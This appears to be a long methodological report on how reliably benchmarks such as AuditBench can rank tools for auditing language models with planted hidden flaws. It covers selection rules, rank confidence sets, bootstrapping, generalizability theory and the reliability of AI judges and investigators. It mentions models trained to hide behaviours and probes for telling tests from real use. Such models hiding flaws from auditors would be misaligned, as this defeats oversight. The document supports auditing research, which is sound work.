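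Often a laboratory only needs to know which tool to use, not the whole order. In 1954, the statistician Robert Bechhofer worked out how many observations an experimenter needs to pick the best of several options with a stated probability. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (Sobel and Huyett, 1957) extended this to success rates.

Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses the smallest lead that matters, such as 10 points, and the desired probability of picking correctly, such as 90%. If the best option leads by less than the chosen margin, it matters little which of the close contenders wins. After the experiment, the experimenter picks the option with the highest success rate, without any significance test.

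To find the number of observations, Sobel and Huyett considered the worst case. All the rivals are equally good and trail the best by exactly the smallest lead that matters, so each has a good chance of getting lucky. The success rates also lie on either side of 50%, where results vary most. For a 90% chance of choosing correctly, each option then needs this many observations:

| Options | 5-point lead | 10-point lead | 20-point lead | 30-point lead | 40-point lead |
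|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 329 | 83 | 21 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 601 | 150 | 38 | 17 | 9 |
| 10 | 890 | 222 | 55 | 24 | 13 |

The number of observations needed grows slowly as options are added. Sobel and Huyett found that it rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of options. Extending the line to AuditBench's 13 configurations gives about 240 observations for a 10-point lead.

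Knowing something about the success rates in advance can reduce the number of observations needed. If an experimenter knows that the best of four options succeeds at least 95% of the time and the others at most 80%, 28 observations of each are enough, compared with 67 for a 15-point lead in the worst case. This doesn't help much with AuditBench, because its success rates of 22% to 58% are close to the worst case.

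AuditBench has 896 runs per configuration, which would be enough to pick the best of ten tools when it leads by 5 points if every run had the same chance of success, as the tables assume. In AuditBench, that chance varies a great deal from flaw to flaw, so to measure performance on new flaws, each observation would have to be a different flaw, tried once with each tool. The true requirement may be somewhat lower than the tables suggest, because they do not allow for testing all the tools on the same flaws, which usually helps.

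Bechhofer's method for averages can account for the variation between flaws. With the assumed standard deviation of 25 points and 13 configurations, a benchmark needs about 130 flaws for a 90% chance of picking the best tool when that tool leads by 4.8 points. With 14 flaws, the best tool would have to lead by about 15 points for the same chance.

Choosing the best of 13 tools takes fewer flaws than the 210 or so needed to show a 4.8-point difference between two, because the selection rule only has to pick the right tool, while a significance test also has to show that luck is an implausible explanation. The rule picks a winner even if all the tools are equally good. This does no harm to a laboratory that has to use one of them anyway, but it would mislead a reader who takes the winner for a proven improvement. The laboratory can say, with 90% confidence in these examples, that no other tool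 is better than the chosen one by more than the smallest lead that mattered.

### How a fresh set of flaws would change the top three

The top of AuditBench's ranking shows how uncertain such a choice can be. Suppose the published success rates of the three scaffolded tools were exactly right for the whole population of flaws, and a laboratory planted 14 new flaws of the same kind to test the tools again. Text completion's true lead over user sampling would be 4.8 points, but the measured lead would have a standard error of 6.7 points, so text completion would score below user sampling about 24% of the time.

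If prefilling is included in the comparison, text completion would come first about 68% of the time, user sampling about 20% and prefilling about 12%. The three would keep their published order only about 40% of the time. These figures ignore the remaining chance variation between runs, which would make the order slightly less stable.

These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if the published gap of 4.8 points were exact, though it is an estimate from 14 flaws. Allowing for error in both the old and new measurements raises the chance of a reversal from 24% to about 31%. The chance could be higher still, since the top-ranked tool often owes some of its score to luck.

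### Confidence sets for ranks

A laboratory can report this uncertainty by giving each tool a range of ranks instead of a single one. Economists use such ranges for league tables of countries, schools and neighbourhoods. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, set out a general method, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe free software for it. For one tool chosen in advance, a simple version has four steps:

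1. Calculate the tool's lead or deficit against every rival, with a standard error for each.
2. Simulate many experiments with the same amount of noise but no real differences. In each one, record the largest difference between the tool and any rival, measured in standard errors. Find the value that this largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the simulations.
3. Use that value, in place of the usual 1.96, to draw an interval around each lead or deficit. Count the rivals that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse.
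4. The tool's best possible rank is one more than the number of clearly better rivals. Its worst possible rank is the total number of tools minus the number of clearly worse rivals.

For 13 configurations with equal noise, the value in the second step is about 2.8. With the assumed standard error of 6.7 points, text completion is clearly better than any configuration it leads by more than about 18.5 points. These configurations include no tool, the three unscaffolded prompting tools, Petri and honesty steering, so text completion can rank no lower than seventh. It is not clearly better than the other two scaffolded tools, so its range includes at least the first three places. The method relies on a normal approximation, and with only 14 flaws a proper range could be wider.

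Mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, show how wide these ranges can be even with large samples. Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its 95% confidence set runs from 7th to 23rd. To cover the true top five with 95% confidence, they had to list 12 countries. Colombia's 95% confidence set contained only last place. Countries in the middle of the table had many others with similar scores, while those at the ends had few.

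Ranking more items can make a ranking less informative. Mogstad and colleagues also ranked areas of the United States by how far children's incomes depend on their parents'. Their confidence sets were small when they ranked only the 50 most populous areas, but the ranking became much less informative when they included all areas. Auditing papers that add several versions of a tool may have the same problem, since the versions are likely to have similar success rates.

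A range of ranks calculated for one tool is valid only if the laboratory chose that tool before seeing the results. If it finds the winner from the results and then reports that tool's range, it needs simultaneous confidence sets, which cover the true ranks of all the tools at once with 95% probability. These sets are usually wider because they must correct for comparisons between every pair of tools.

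Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the ranges of ranks depend on what counts as a test case. They used 15 language models' answers to 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with each question asked in 100 differently worded prompts. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate test cases, every model's range contained just one rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the test cases, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

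When Neuhof and Benjamini treated 57 of the prompts as the test cases, the ranks stayed clearly separated, so the drop from 570,000 test cases to 57 did not cause the overlap on its own. The models' relative performance varied much more between subjects than between prompts. In an auditing benchmark, the flaws are like the subjects and repeated runs are more like the prompts.

In some subjects, such as virology, the models were almost equivalent. Neuhof and Benjamini counted 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative in this sense. A set of 14 flaws may likewise contain several that every tool finds or every tool misses, leaving fewer to determine the tools' order.

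They also repeated the analysis, counting a model as better only if it led by more than 2 points. The ranges then overlapped even with 570,000 test cases, so many of the differences between the middle-ranked models were statistically clear but too small to matter in practice.

### Resampling the flaws

The bootstrap is a simpler way to see how much a ranking depends on which flaws a benchmark includes. For AuditBench, a researcher would draw 14 flaws at random from the benchmark's 14, putting each one back before the next draw, so some flaws would appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher would then recalculate every tool's success rate on the drawn flaws and rank the tools again. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher could count how often each tool came first, second and so on.

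The bootstrap has to draw whole flaws, and each draw has to include all of that flaw's results from every tool, target model and run. If the researcher drew from the 56 target models instead, the bootstrap would treat four models with the same flaw as independent evidence.

The invented table at the start has only three tools and five flaws, so the result can be worked out exactly. Tool B leads tool A by 90 points on the coding flaw and trails by 10 or 20 points on each of the others. B therefore beats A if the five draws include the coding flaw at least once, and loses to A otherwise. The chance that all five draws miss the coding flaw is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so B wins in about 67% of the resamples. Tool C overtakes A in about 9% of the resamples, all of which include the coding flaw at least twice, but never overtakes B.

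The 67% is the chance of drawing one particular slip at least once in five attempts, not the probability that B is the better tool.

The bootstrap gives no information about kinds of flaw that the benchmark lacks. It also makes results look slightly too stable when there are few flaws. Even in the ideal case, its standard errors are about 11% too small with five flaws and 4% too small with 14. Near-ties are also a problem, because any advantage a tool got by chance from the benchmark's particular flaws is built into every resample. Confidence sets based on the differences between tools are safer for a published claim about ranks.

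### How many test cases other rankings needed

No published study has resampled the flaws of an auditing benchmark to find how many are needed before the order of its tools stops changing. Search engine researchers have worked on this question the longest. They compare search engines on a test collection, which consists of documents, search topics, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Topics are like flaws in that judging them takes a lot of work, and a search method that does well on one may do badly on another.

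Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, measured how often the ranking of two systems would change if researchers used a different set of the same number of topics. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The error rates were higher than they had expected, especially for small sets. An auditing laboratory could do something similar by splitting 14 flaws into two groups of seven in all 1,716 possible ways and counting how often a pair of tools ranks differently on the two groups.

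The recommended number of topics has varied widely. According to *A few good topics*, Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen advised in 1976 that fewer than 75 were of little use, that 250 were usually acceptable, and that some experiments needed 1,000. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees gave evidence that a good experiment needs at least 25 and that 50 is better. A later study by Urbano, Marrero and Martín, quoted in Sakai's *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (2016), concluded that stable rankings require "in most cases a couple hundred" topics.

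These figures are partly for different tasks. Fifty topics may be enough to separate two systems whose scores are far apart, but a stable order also requires separating systems with close scores. Sakai calculated that about 300 topics give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system lists relevant documents earlier.

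The number of topics needed also depends on the choice of score. The same calculation gave more than 700 for a less stable score. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) likewise advised researchers who look only at the first ten results to use many more than 50 queries or to require a very large difference in scores. Auditing benchmarks might therefore rank tools more stably on the same flaws if they used a finer score than right or wrong, such as one that gives partial credit for naming the general area of a flaw. Researchers would have to test this, since partial credit could also reward vague guesses.

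The numbers for search engines don't apply directly to auditing tools, because nobody knows whether the tools' performance varies more or less from flaw to flaw than search engines' performance does from topic to topic. Still, AuditBench has 14 flaws, which is fewer than any of these recommendations.

Language-model benchmarks are much larger, but their close rankings can also change when researchers use only some of the questions. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studied five benchmarks with between 1,267 and 14,042 questions each. The researchers took pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, that scored within 1 point of each other, and rescored them on random halves of each benchmark, chosen to keep the same mix of topics and difficulty.

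Between 11.4% and 34.7% of these near-tied pairs, depending on the benchmark, changed order when scored on a typical random half of the questions instead of all of them. The order would probably change more often between two separate sets of questions, because each half was part of the full benchmark it was compared with. Even with hundreds or thousands of questions, the order of close competitors was not fully stable.

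How far a lead can be trusted depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the lead. If two models differ on 30% of 10,000 questions, a 1-point lead is nearly two standard errors. On the assumptions used for AuditBench, the 4.8-point lead between its top two tools is only about 0.7 of a standard error, so by this measure the tools are much closer to a tie than the two models are.

### Stable rankings with an unstable top

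Some questions are easier for one family of models than for another, even when the models are otherwise equally able. Zheng and Yang also tried keeping the half of the questions where this effect was smallest, instead of a random half, again preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. To keep the test fair, they chose the questions using models from one group of developers and scored models from another.

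The overall ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But 30.9% to 47.1% of the near-tied pairs did. On four of the five benchmarks, this was 17 to 29 percentage points more than in the random halves. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the careful selection made no difference because random halves also reversed about a third of the near-ties.

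Tau can be high in such cases because it weights every pair equally, and most pairs in a wide field are far apart and easy to order. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With AuditBench's 13 configurations, two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two would have a tau of 0.97. If one ranking reversed the top three, tau would still be 0.92, even though that ranking placed the best tool third.

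Another measure, AP correlation, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For each tool below first place, it takes the share of the tools ranked above it that belong above it, averages these shares, and rescales the result so that 1 means perfect agreement. Swapping the top two tools lowers it to 0.83 and reversing the top three lowers it to 0.67, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.99. A laboratory that mainly wants to know the best tool should report AP correlation or how often the winner changes.

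Tau and AP correlation each compare two rankings, but the true ranking can't be observed. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, proposed ways to estimate the expected value of both measures between a test collection's ranking and the true one. For auditing tools, such an estimate would be more informative than comparing two rankings based on the same 14 flaws, which may agree because they share the same bias.

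### Tiers instead of ranks

A benchmark that can't establish an exact order could group its tools into tiers. AuditBench's three scaffolded prompting tools are an obvious candidate for a top tier, since they took the top three places in both versions of the benchmark. Reporting them as a group would keep most of the useful information and leave out the order among the three, which is the least reliable part and which the data do not establish.

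Tools can't always be sorted into consistent tiers, however, because one tool may not be clearly different from two others that are clearly different from each other. Suppose a lead has to exceed 14 points to be significant, and three tools have success rates of 58%, 48% and 38%. The first is clearly better than the third, but the second is not clearly different from either. Any set of tiers would either separate two tools that aren't clearly different or put the first and third together.

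Srinivasan and Menzies list only the agents whose accuracy is not significantly different from the leader's, rather than dividing the whole ranking into groups. A buyer can choose among those agents by price. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the cost and accuracy chart shows four cheaper agents in the leader's group. An auditing laboratory could likewise choose among the leading tools by the computing or model access each one needs.

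A large top group may mean that the benchmark is too small. On SciCode, no pair of agents differed significantly after correction, so every agent belonged to the leader's group. With few enough flaws to test on, every auditing tool would also be in the top group. Tools in the same group may therefore differ in quality. AuditBench's standard error of 6.7 points is too large to establish that two such tools are within 10 points of each other.

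The most useful format is probably a table of success rates with a confidence set for each tool's rank and a list of the pairs whose order the benchmark can't determine. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes this distinction for language models and calls a pair "unresolved" when the interval for the difference between the two contains zero. With this format, readers can see, for example, that text completion clearly beats honesty steering but that its order relative to user sampling is unknown.

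A laboratory that only wants a good tool can also stop testing the weak ones early. Successive halving gives every candidate a small test, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats this with larger tests for the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated the method on SWE-bench Verified Mini at a quarter of the cost of full testing. It chose the highest-scoring agent within a price limit only 60.5% of the time, but its choices were on average just 1.4 points less accurate than that agent. For auditing tools, this would reduce the number of runs but not the number of planted flaws needed, so it would make the choice more reliable on new flaws only if the laboratory used the savings to plant more of them.

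## Which sources of error more test cases reduce, and which they do not

Planting more flaws makes a ranking of tools more reliable only if the ranking depends on which flaws were chosen. It may also depend on the training recipes, the AI agent that investigates, and the language model that grades the agent's guesses. With only one recipe, one agent, and one grader, even a thousand flaws would not reduce that dependence. Generalizability theory is a way to measure each source of error separately and calculate which ones a larger benchmark would reduce.

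The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the textbook most later work cites. The theory comes from educational testing, where a student's essay mark depends on the topic and the examiner as well as on how well the student writes. An exam board with extra money can set more topics or hire more examiners, and the better choice depends on whether the topic or the examiner changes the students' ranking more.

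### Variance components and the generalizability coefficient

The method has two stages. In a generalizability study (G-study), researchers collect scores under many combinations of conditions and estimate the variance components, which are the amounts of variation that come from each source. In a decision study (D-study), they use these components to calculate, without collecting new data, how reliable the scores would be with more topics, more examiners or some other design.

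For auditing tools, a G-study would treat the result of each run as the sum of several effects:

- The tool effect is a tool's lasting advantage or disadvantage compared with the other tools. Ideally, a ranking would depend on this alone.
- The flaw and recipe effects make some target models harder than others for every tool.
- The tool-by-flaw effect makes a tool unusually good or bad at finding a particular flaw, as Petri was with deference to users.
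- The tool-by-recipe effect makes a tool unusually good or bad with a particular recipe, as scaffolded text completion was with document-trained models.
- The three-way effect makes a tool suit one combination of flaw and recipe, beyond what the other effects explain.
- The run effect is the chance variation between repeated runs.

If every tool faces the same target models, the flaw and recipe effects leave the ranking unchanged. The error that can change it is the relative error:

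relative error = tool-by-flaw variance / flaws + tool-by-recipe variance / recipes + three-way variance / (flaws × recipes) + run variance / all runs with one tool

The generalizability coefficient is the tool variance divided by the sum of the tool variance and the relative error. It equals the squared correlation between the tools' measured success rates and their true ones, so a coefficient of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. Researchers often aim for a coefficient of at least 0.8.

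A claim about a tool's success rate has more sources of error than a claim about its rank. If a laboratory says that a tool finds 58% of hidden flaws, that figure depends on how hard the flaws and recipes were. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a separate coefficient for such claims, which counts these differences in difficulty as error and so is never higher than the coefficient for ranking.

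### An invented example

Nobody has published a G-study of auditing tools, so the variance components below are invented. The tool variance is 0.010, so the tools' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The design follows AuditBench, with 14 flaws, 4 recipes and 16 runs with each tool on each target model.

| Component | Invented variance | Divided by | Contribution to relative error |
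|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-by-flaw | 0.030 | 14 flaws | 0.0021 |
| Tool-by-recipe | 0.006 | 4 recipes | 0.0015 |
| Three-way | 0.020 | 56 target models | 0.0004 |
| Run | 0.150 | 896 runs | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | 0.0042 |

The coefficient is 0.010 / 0.0142, or 0.71.

These values are compatible with what is known about AuditBench, though many other sets of values would fit just as well. A tool-by-flaw variance of 0.030 gives the gap between two tools a standard deviation of about 24 points across flaws, close to the 25 points assumed in the earlier calculations. The invented tool variance and relative error add up to about 0.014, which is also the variance of the nine overall success rates in the AuditBench results table.

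A D-study with these components gives the following coefficients:

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 14 flaws, 4 recipes, 16 runs per target model | 0.71 |
| 14 flaws, 4 recipes, 64 runs per target model | 0.71 |
| 28 flaws, 4 recipes, 16 runs per target model | 0.78 |
| 56 flaws, each planted with one of the 4 recipes, 16 runs per target model | 0.80 |
| Unlimited flaws, 4 recipes | 0.87 |
| Unlimited flaws, 1 recipe | 0.625 |

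As before, more runs add almost nothing. More flaws help, but only up to 0.87, because the tool-by-recipe part of the error stays at 0.0015 however many flaws the laboratory plants.

With one recipe instead of four, this term is four times as large. Even with unlimited flaws, a one-recipe benchmark would then rank the tools less reliably than a benchmark with 14 flaws and four recipes. One recipe would be enough if the tool-by-recipe variance were close to zero, but the large differences between recipes in AuditBench make that unlikely.

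The design in the fourth row uses as many target models and runs as AuditBench but plants each flaw once instead of four times. This raises the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.80, although it would make differences between recipes harder to see.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the four recipes are a sample from a larger set. If a claim is only about those four, the tool-by-recipe variance no longer counts as error, so the coefficient for AuditBench's design rises from 0.71 to 0.81.

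### Measured ceilings with a single judge

A reliability ceiling is the highest reliability coefficient a design can reach by adding test cases alone. Anand measured this ceiling for benchmarks in which an AI judge scores each chat answer from 0 to 5. Nine judges scored the answers of at least 42 AI systems to four sets of questions, three times each, producing about 350,000 judgments. The systems correspond to auditing tools, the questions to flaws, and the judges to the language model that grades the investigator's guesses.

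A judge may favour one system's style over another's, and this preference stays the same however many questions the systems answer. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient therefore approaches

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The system-by-judge variance depends on which judges a researcher might have used, so Anand calculated the ceilings for two panels:

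| Set of questions | Ceiling for one judge, all nine judges considered | Ceiling for one judge, six current judges considered |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Questions chosen because systems score differently on them | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Anand regards the six current judges as the main panel. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of a judge already on the panel, and few researchers would choose them for real work. With the main panel, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. On the fourth, MT-Bench, a benchmark with 30 questions would need five judges to reach 0.8, or 25 judges if all nine are included in the analysis.

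The remedy depends on the assumption that averaging several judges divides the system-by-judge variance by the number of judges. Anand tested this by combining judges into groups of two or three and measuring how much the groups disagreed. The measured variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value, so D-study calculations of this kind seem to work well for AI judges.

The ceiling also depends on what the judge has to decide. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling in the table. But with this question, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type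 was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could produce an improvement of typical size from the order alone.

### The model that grades the guesses

AuditBench's single grader answers a yes-or-no question about a known flaw, and graders probably disagree less on such questions than judges do when giving scores from 0 to 5. Differences between graders could still favour some tools. If one tool leads investigators to guess "biased about politics" and another leads them to guess "favours Russia's geopolitical interests", a lenient grader would help the tool that produces vaguer guesses.

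Some disagreement between judges does not affect a ranking. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied three language models' judgements of whether 141 replies from the AILuminate safety benchmark were safe. Differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. A strict judge would lower every auditing tool's success rate without changing the order. Another 16.7% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and any tendency to favour one system over another would be part of that share.

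Human graders are not necessarily better. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a benchmark in which three annotators rate the emojis that language models choose for a sentence. It reports that differences between the models made up only 0.7% of the total variation, compared with 22.1% for differences between the annotators. The coefficient for ranking the models was 0.336. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases.

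More graders make a ranking more repeatable, but they may all make the same mistake. Anand compared AI judges with three human experts on a set of news summaries. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### The investigator and the tool's own settings

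AuditBench also uses only one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and another might make more use of the plain prompting tools that Haiku neglected. The benchmark can't show how much the ranking would change, because measuring tool-by-investigator variance requires at least two investigators.

The missing variance makes the ranking look more reliable than it is, because an advantage that a tool has only with Haiku can't be distinguished from a lasting one. Suppose the tool-by-investigator variance is 0.005 and the tool-by-grader variance is 0.001, both again invented. A G-study with one investigator and one grader would add these to the tool variance and report a coefficient of 0.79. The true coefficient for a claim that extends to other investigators and graders would be 0.50.

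In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on nine benchmarks for AI agents. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it use tools and take actions, and the same model can do well with some software and badly with other software. The coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and software, but fell to between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models themselves, because the order then had to hold for other software too.

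More tasks would have helped very little. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three kinds of agent software, so these estimates are rough.

Whether AuditBench has the same problem depends on how a laboratory wants to use the result. The higher coefficient is right for a laboratory that will run its audits with Claude Haiku 4.5, because it can treat the tool and the investigator as one system, but a laboratory with a stronger investigator needs the lower coefficient.

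A tool's own settings can also have a large effect. The closest thing to a G-study of an interpretability tool is *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026). It examines a probe meant to show how well a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. To build the probe, researchers record the model's activity on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that do not, then subtract one average from the other. They have to choose the wording of both kinds of prompt, and published descriptions of the method omit that wording.

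Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and applied the probes to four models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With some pairs of wordings, larger models scored higher (a correlation of up to 0.94 with the logarithm of size), and with others they scored lower (down to −0.99). Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and either result could have come from the choice of wording.

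The coefficient for ranking the four models with one pair of wordings was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Four models is a very small sample, and the results differed in size in two other model families. The highest coefficient in any of the three families was 0.263, far below 0.8.

Noël ranked models with one tool, not tools with one another, so these numbers can't be transferred to AuditBench. But Sheshadri and colleagues made the direction for honesty steering by the same kind of subtraction as Noël's probe, using a single pair of transcripts, one honest and one deceptive. Noël found that directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction. The choice of pair may therefore partly explain why honesty steering had the lowest published overall success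 rate. Testing this would require a benchmark with several versions of the tool, built from different pairs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory can often make a ranking more reliable without planting more flaws or making more runs. The table below uses the invented components from both examples and assumes no further interactions with the investigator or grader. Every row has 56 target models and 896 runs with each tool.

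| Use of the 56 target models and 896 runs | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 14 flaws, 4 recipes each, 1 investigator, 1 grader | 0.50 |
| The same, with the runs divided among 4 investigators | 0.61 |
| The same, with 4 investigators and 3 graders | 0.63 |
| 56 flaws, 1 recipe each, 4 investigators, 3 graders | 0.71 |

For comparison, unlimited flaws with four recipes, one investigator and one grader would give a coefficient of only 0.57. Dividing the existing runs among four investigators would therefore raise the coefficient more than adding any number of new flaws. This result depends on the invented value of 0.005 for the tool-by-investigator variance. If that variance were 0.001, using four investigators would raise the coefficient by only about 0.03.

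The rows don't require exactly the same resources. Other investigators may be more expensive to run than Haiku. Extra graders add little expense because each reads only ten guesses. Planting 56 flaws once each takes about twice as much training data as planting 14 flaws four times. For its 14 flaws, AuditBench needs 28 sets of training data, one of transcripts and one of documents for each flaw.

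A simple way to decide what to add next is to compare how much each option would reduce the relative error for the resources it requires. In the first row of the table, having a second investigator do half of the runs would reduce the error by 0.0025. Adding a fifteenth flaw, planted with all four recipes, would reduce it by about 0.0002 and require four new target models.

Anand worked out how best to divide a fixed number of AI judgments on MT-Bench between questions and judges. The best division was 30 questions and four judges for 120 judgments per system, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080. In both cases, each judge should score each answer only once, because adding a judge averages out chance variation just as well as repeating a judgment does. For the same reason, it is better to add new investigators than to repeat runs with the same one.

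The best division can differ greatly between benchmarks. On the safety replies, where judges caused most of the variance, Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, and the best plan was to use all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompt.

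Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which situation applies. An auditing laboratory could start with AuditBench's existing results, which are enough to estimate the tool, flaw, recipe and run components. To estimate the investigator and grader components, it would need new data, which it could get by having several graders assess the guesses already made and by repeating part of the benchmark with three or four other investigators. The pilot should include most of the tools, because the aim is to see whether their order changes.

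Spreading test cases over several benchmarks can also make rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimated that a fixed number of tasks would rank models with a coefficient of about 0.44 if they all came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if they came from nine. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost roughly $8,000 and still give a coefficient of about 0.71.

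AuditBench's flaws all come from one research group, and its main results use one base model. If some tools suit that group's flaws or that base model better than other tools do, 14 flaws planted by several groups in several base models would rank the tools more reliably than 14 more from the same group in the same model. AuditBench's second set of target models, built on Qwen3-14B, would allow a first test of whether the ranking depends on the base model.

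### Why the coefficient is itself uncertain

All these calculations assume the variance components are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them, and the tool variance is the hardest to estimate because a benchmark usually compares only a few tools.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of agent software, and scored 60,112 responses. Even with this many responses, the coefficient for ranking the models by overall safety was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to very good.

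The interval is so wide because the 60,112 responses came from only six models. One model had no usable results on one benchmark, so the main estimate uses the other five models. The coefficient also varied widely with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 0.37 with all six models and a method that handles missing results, and 0 before Gringras excluded some of the data.

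The largest component in Gringras's analysis, at 58.8% of the variance, was the model-by-benchmark interaction, which means that models that were safe by one benchmark's standard were often less safe by another's. Gringras also carried out a D-study, which projected a coefficient of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models. The uncertainty in the original estimate also applies to this projection. Gringras concludes that a single overall safety score should not decide whether a developer releases a model, and recommends reporting each benchmark's results separately.

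AuditBench would do only slightly better. With its 13 configurations and a coefficient of 0.71, the 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.89, even if the relative error were known exactly and the tools' success rates were normally distributed. With five tools, it would run from about 0.18 to 0.96. More flaws or runs would narrow these intervals only by reducing the relative error, and the uncertainty about the tool variance would remain.

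Similar tools add less information than the same number of independent tools. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analyse more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that many are slightly altered copies of a few originals, which makes results look more precise than they are. AuditBench includes three prompting techniques in two versions each, so its 13 configurations probably provide less information than 13 independent tools would.

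The coefficient also depends on which tools a benchmark includes. For this reason, *EveTAR* (2017), which describes a collection for testing search systems on Arabic tweets, uses the coefficient to assess one particular ranking and not the collection as a whole. At the top of AuditBench's table, the success rates of the three scaffolded tools have a variance of about 0.001. With the invented components, relative error alone would produce a variance of about 0.004 among three equally good tools. The estimated coefficient for these three would therefore be zero, although it is 0.71 for all the tools together. Adding a few useless tools to a benchmark would raise its coefficient without making it any better at separating the best tools.

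### Reporting the minimum detectable difference

For these reasons, Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which does not involve the tool variance at all. Anand's formula is

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

The relative error depends on interactions, which researchers can estimate much more precisely than the system variance because every combination of a system with a question or judge contributes information. In Anand's data, the 95% interval for the minimum detectable difference extended about 7% to either side, while the interval for the system variance extended more than 100%.

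The same should hold, to a lesser degree, for auditing tools. With 13 configurations and 14 flaws, 156 independent comparisons contribute to the tool-by-flaw variance, while only 12 contribute to the tool variance. This assumes that the gaps between pairs of tools vary by similar amounts from flaw to flaw. A few extreme flaws could still distort the estimate.

With the invented relative error of 0.0042, the formula gives a significance threshold of about 18 points, or about 26 with the factor of 2.8 needed for 80% power. Scaffolded text completion's measured lead of 22.5 points over no tool exceeds 18, so it would be significant for a claim about new flaws and new recipes. If the claim also had to cover new investigators and graders, the threshold would rise to about 28 points and the lead would not be significant.

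A reader can compare a claimed improvement with the minimum detectable difference. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were smaller than the difference the benchmark can detect with one judge. Of the 53 published improvements in win rates, 37 were too small to detect. The improvements that were too small may still be real, but those benchmarks could not have shown it.

Most papers leave out information that a reader would need for such a check. Anand compiled a list of 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, drew a sample of 320 and found 227 that compared systems using an AI judge. A language model coded what each paper disclosed:

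| Information in the paper | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test questions | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with the model 88% of the time, and the two disagreed about repetition in only one paper. Just under two thirds of the papers both named the judge and stated the number of questions, the minimum a reader needs to estimate the smallest detectable difference.

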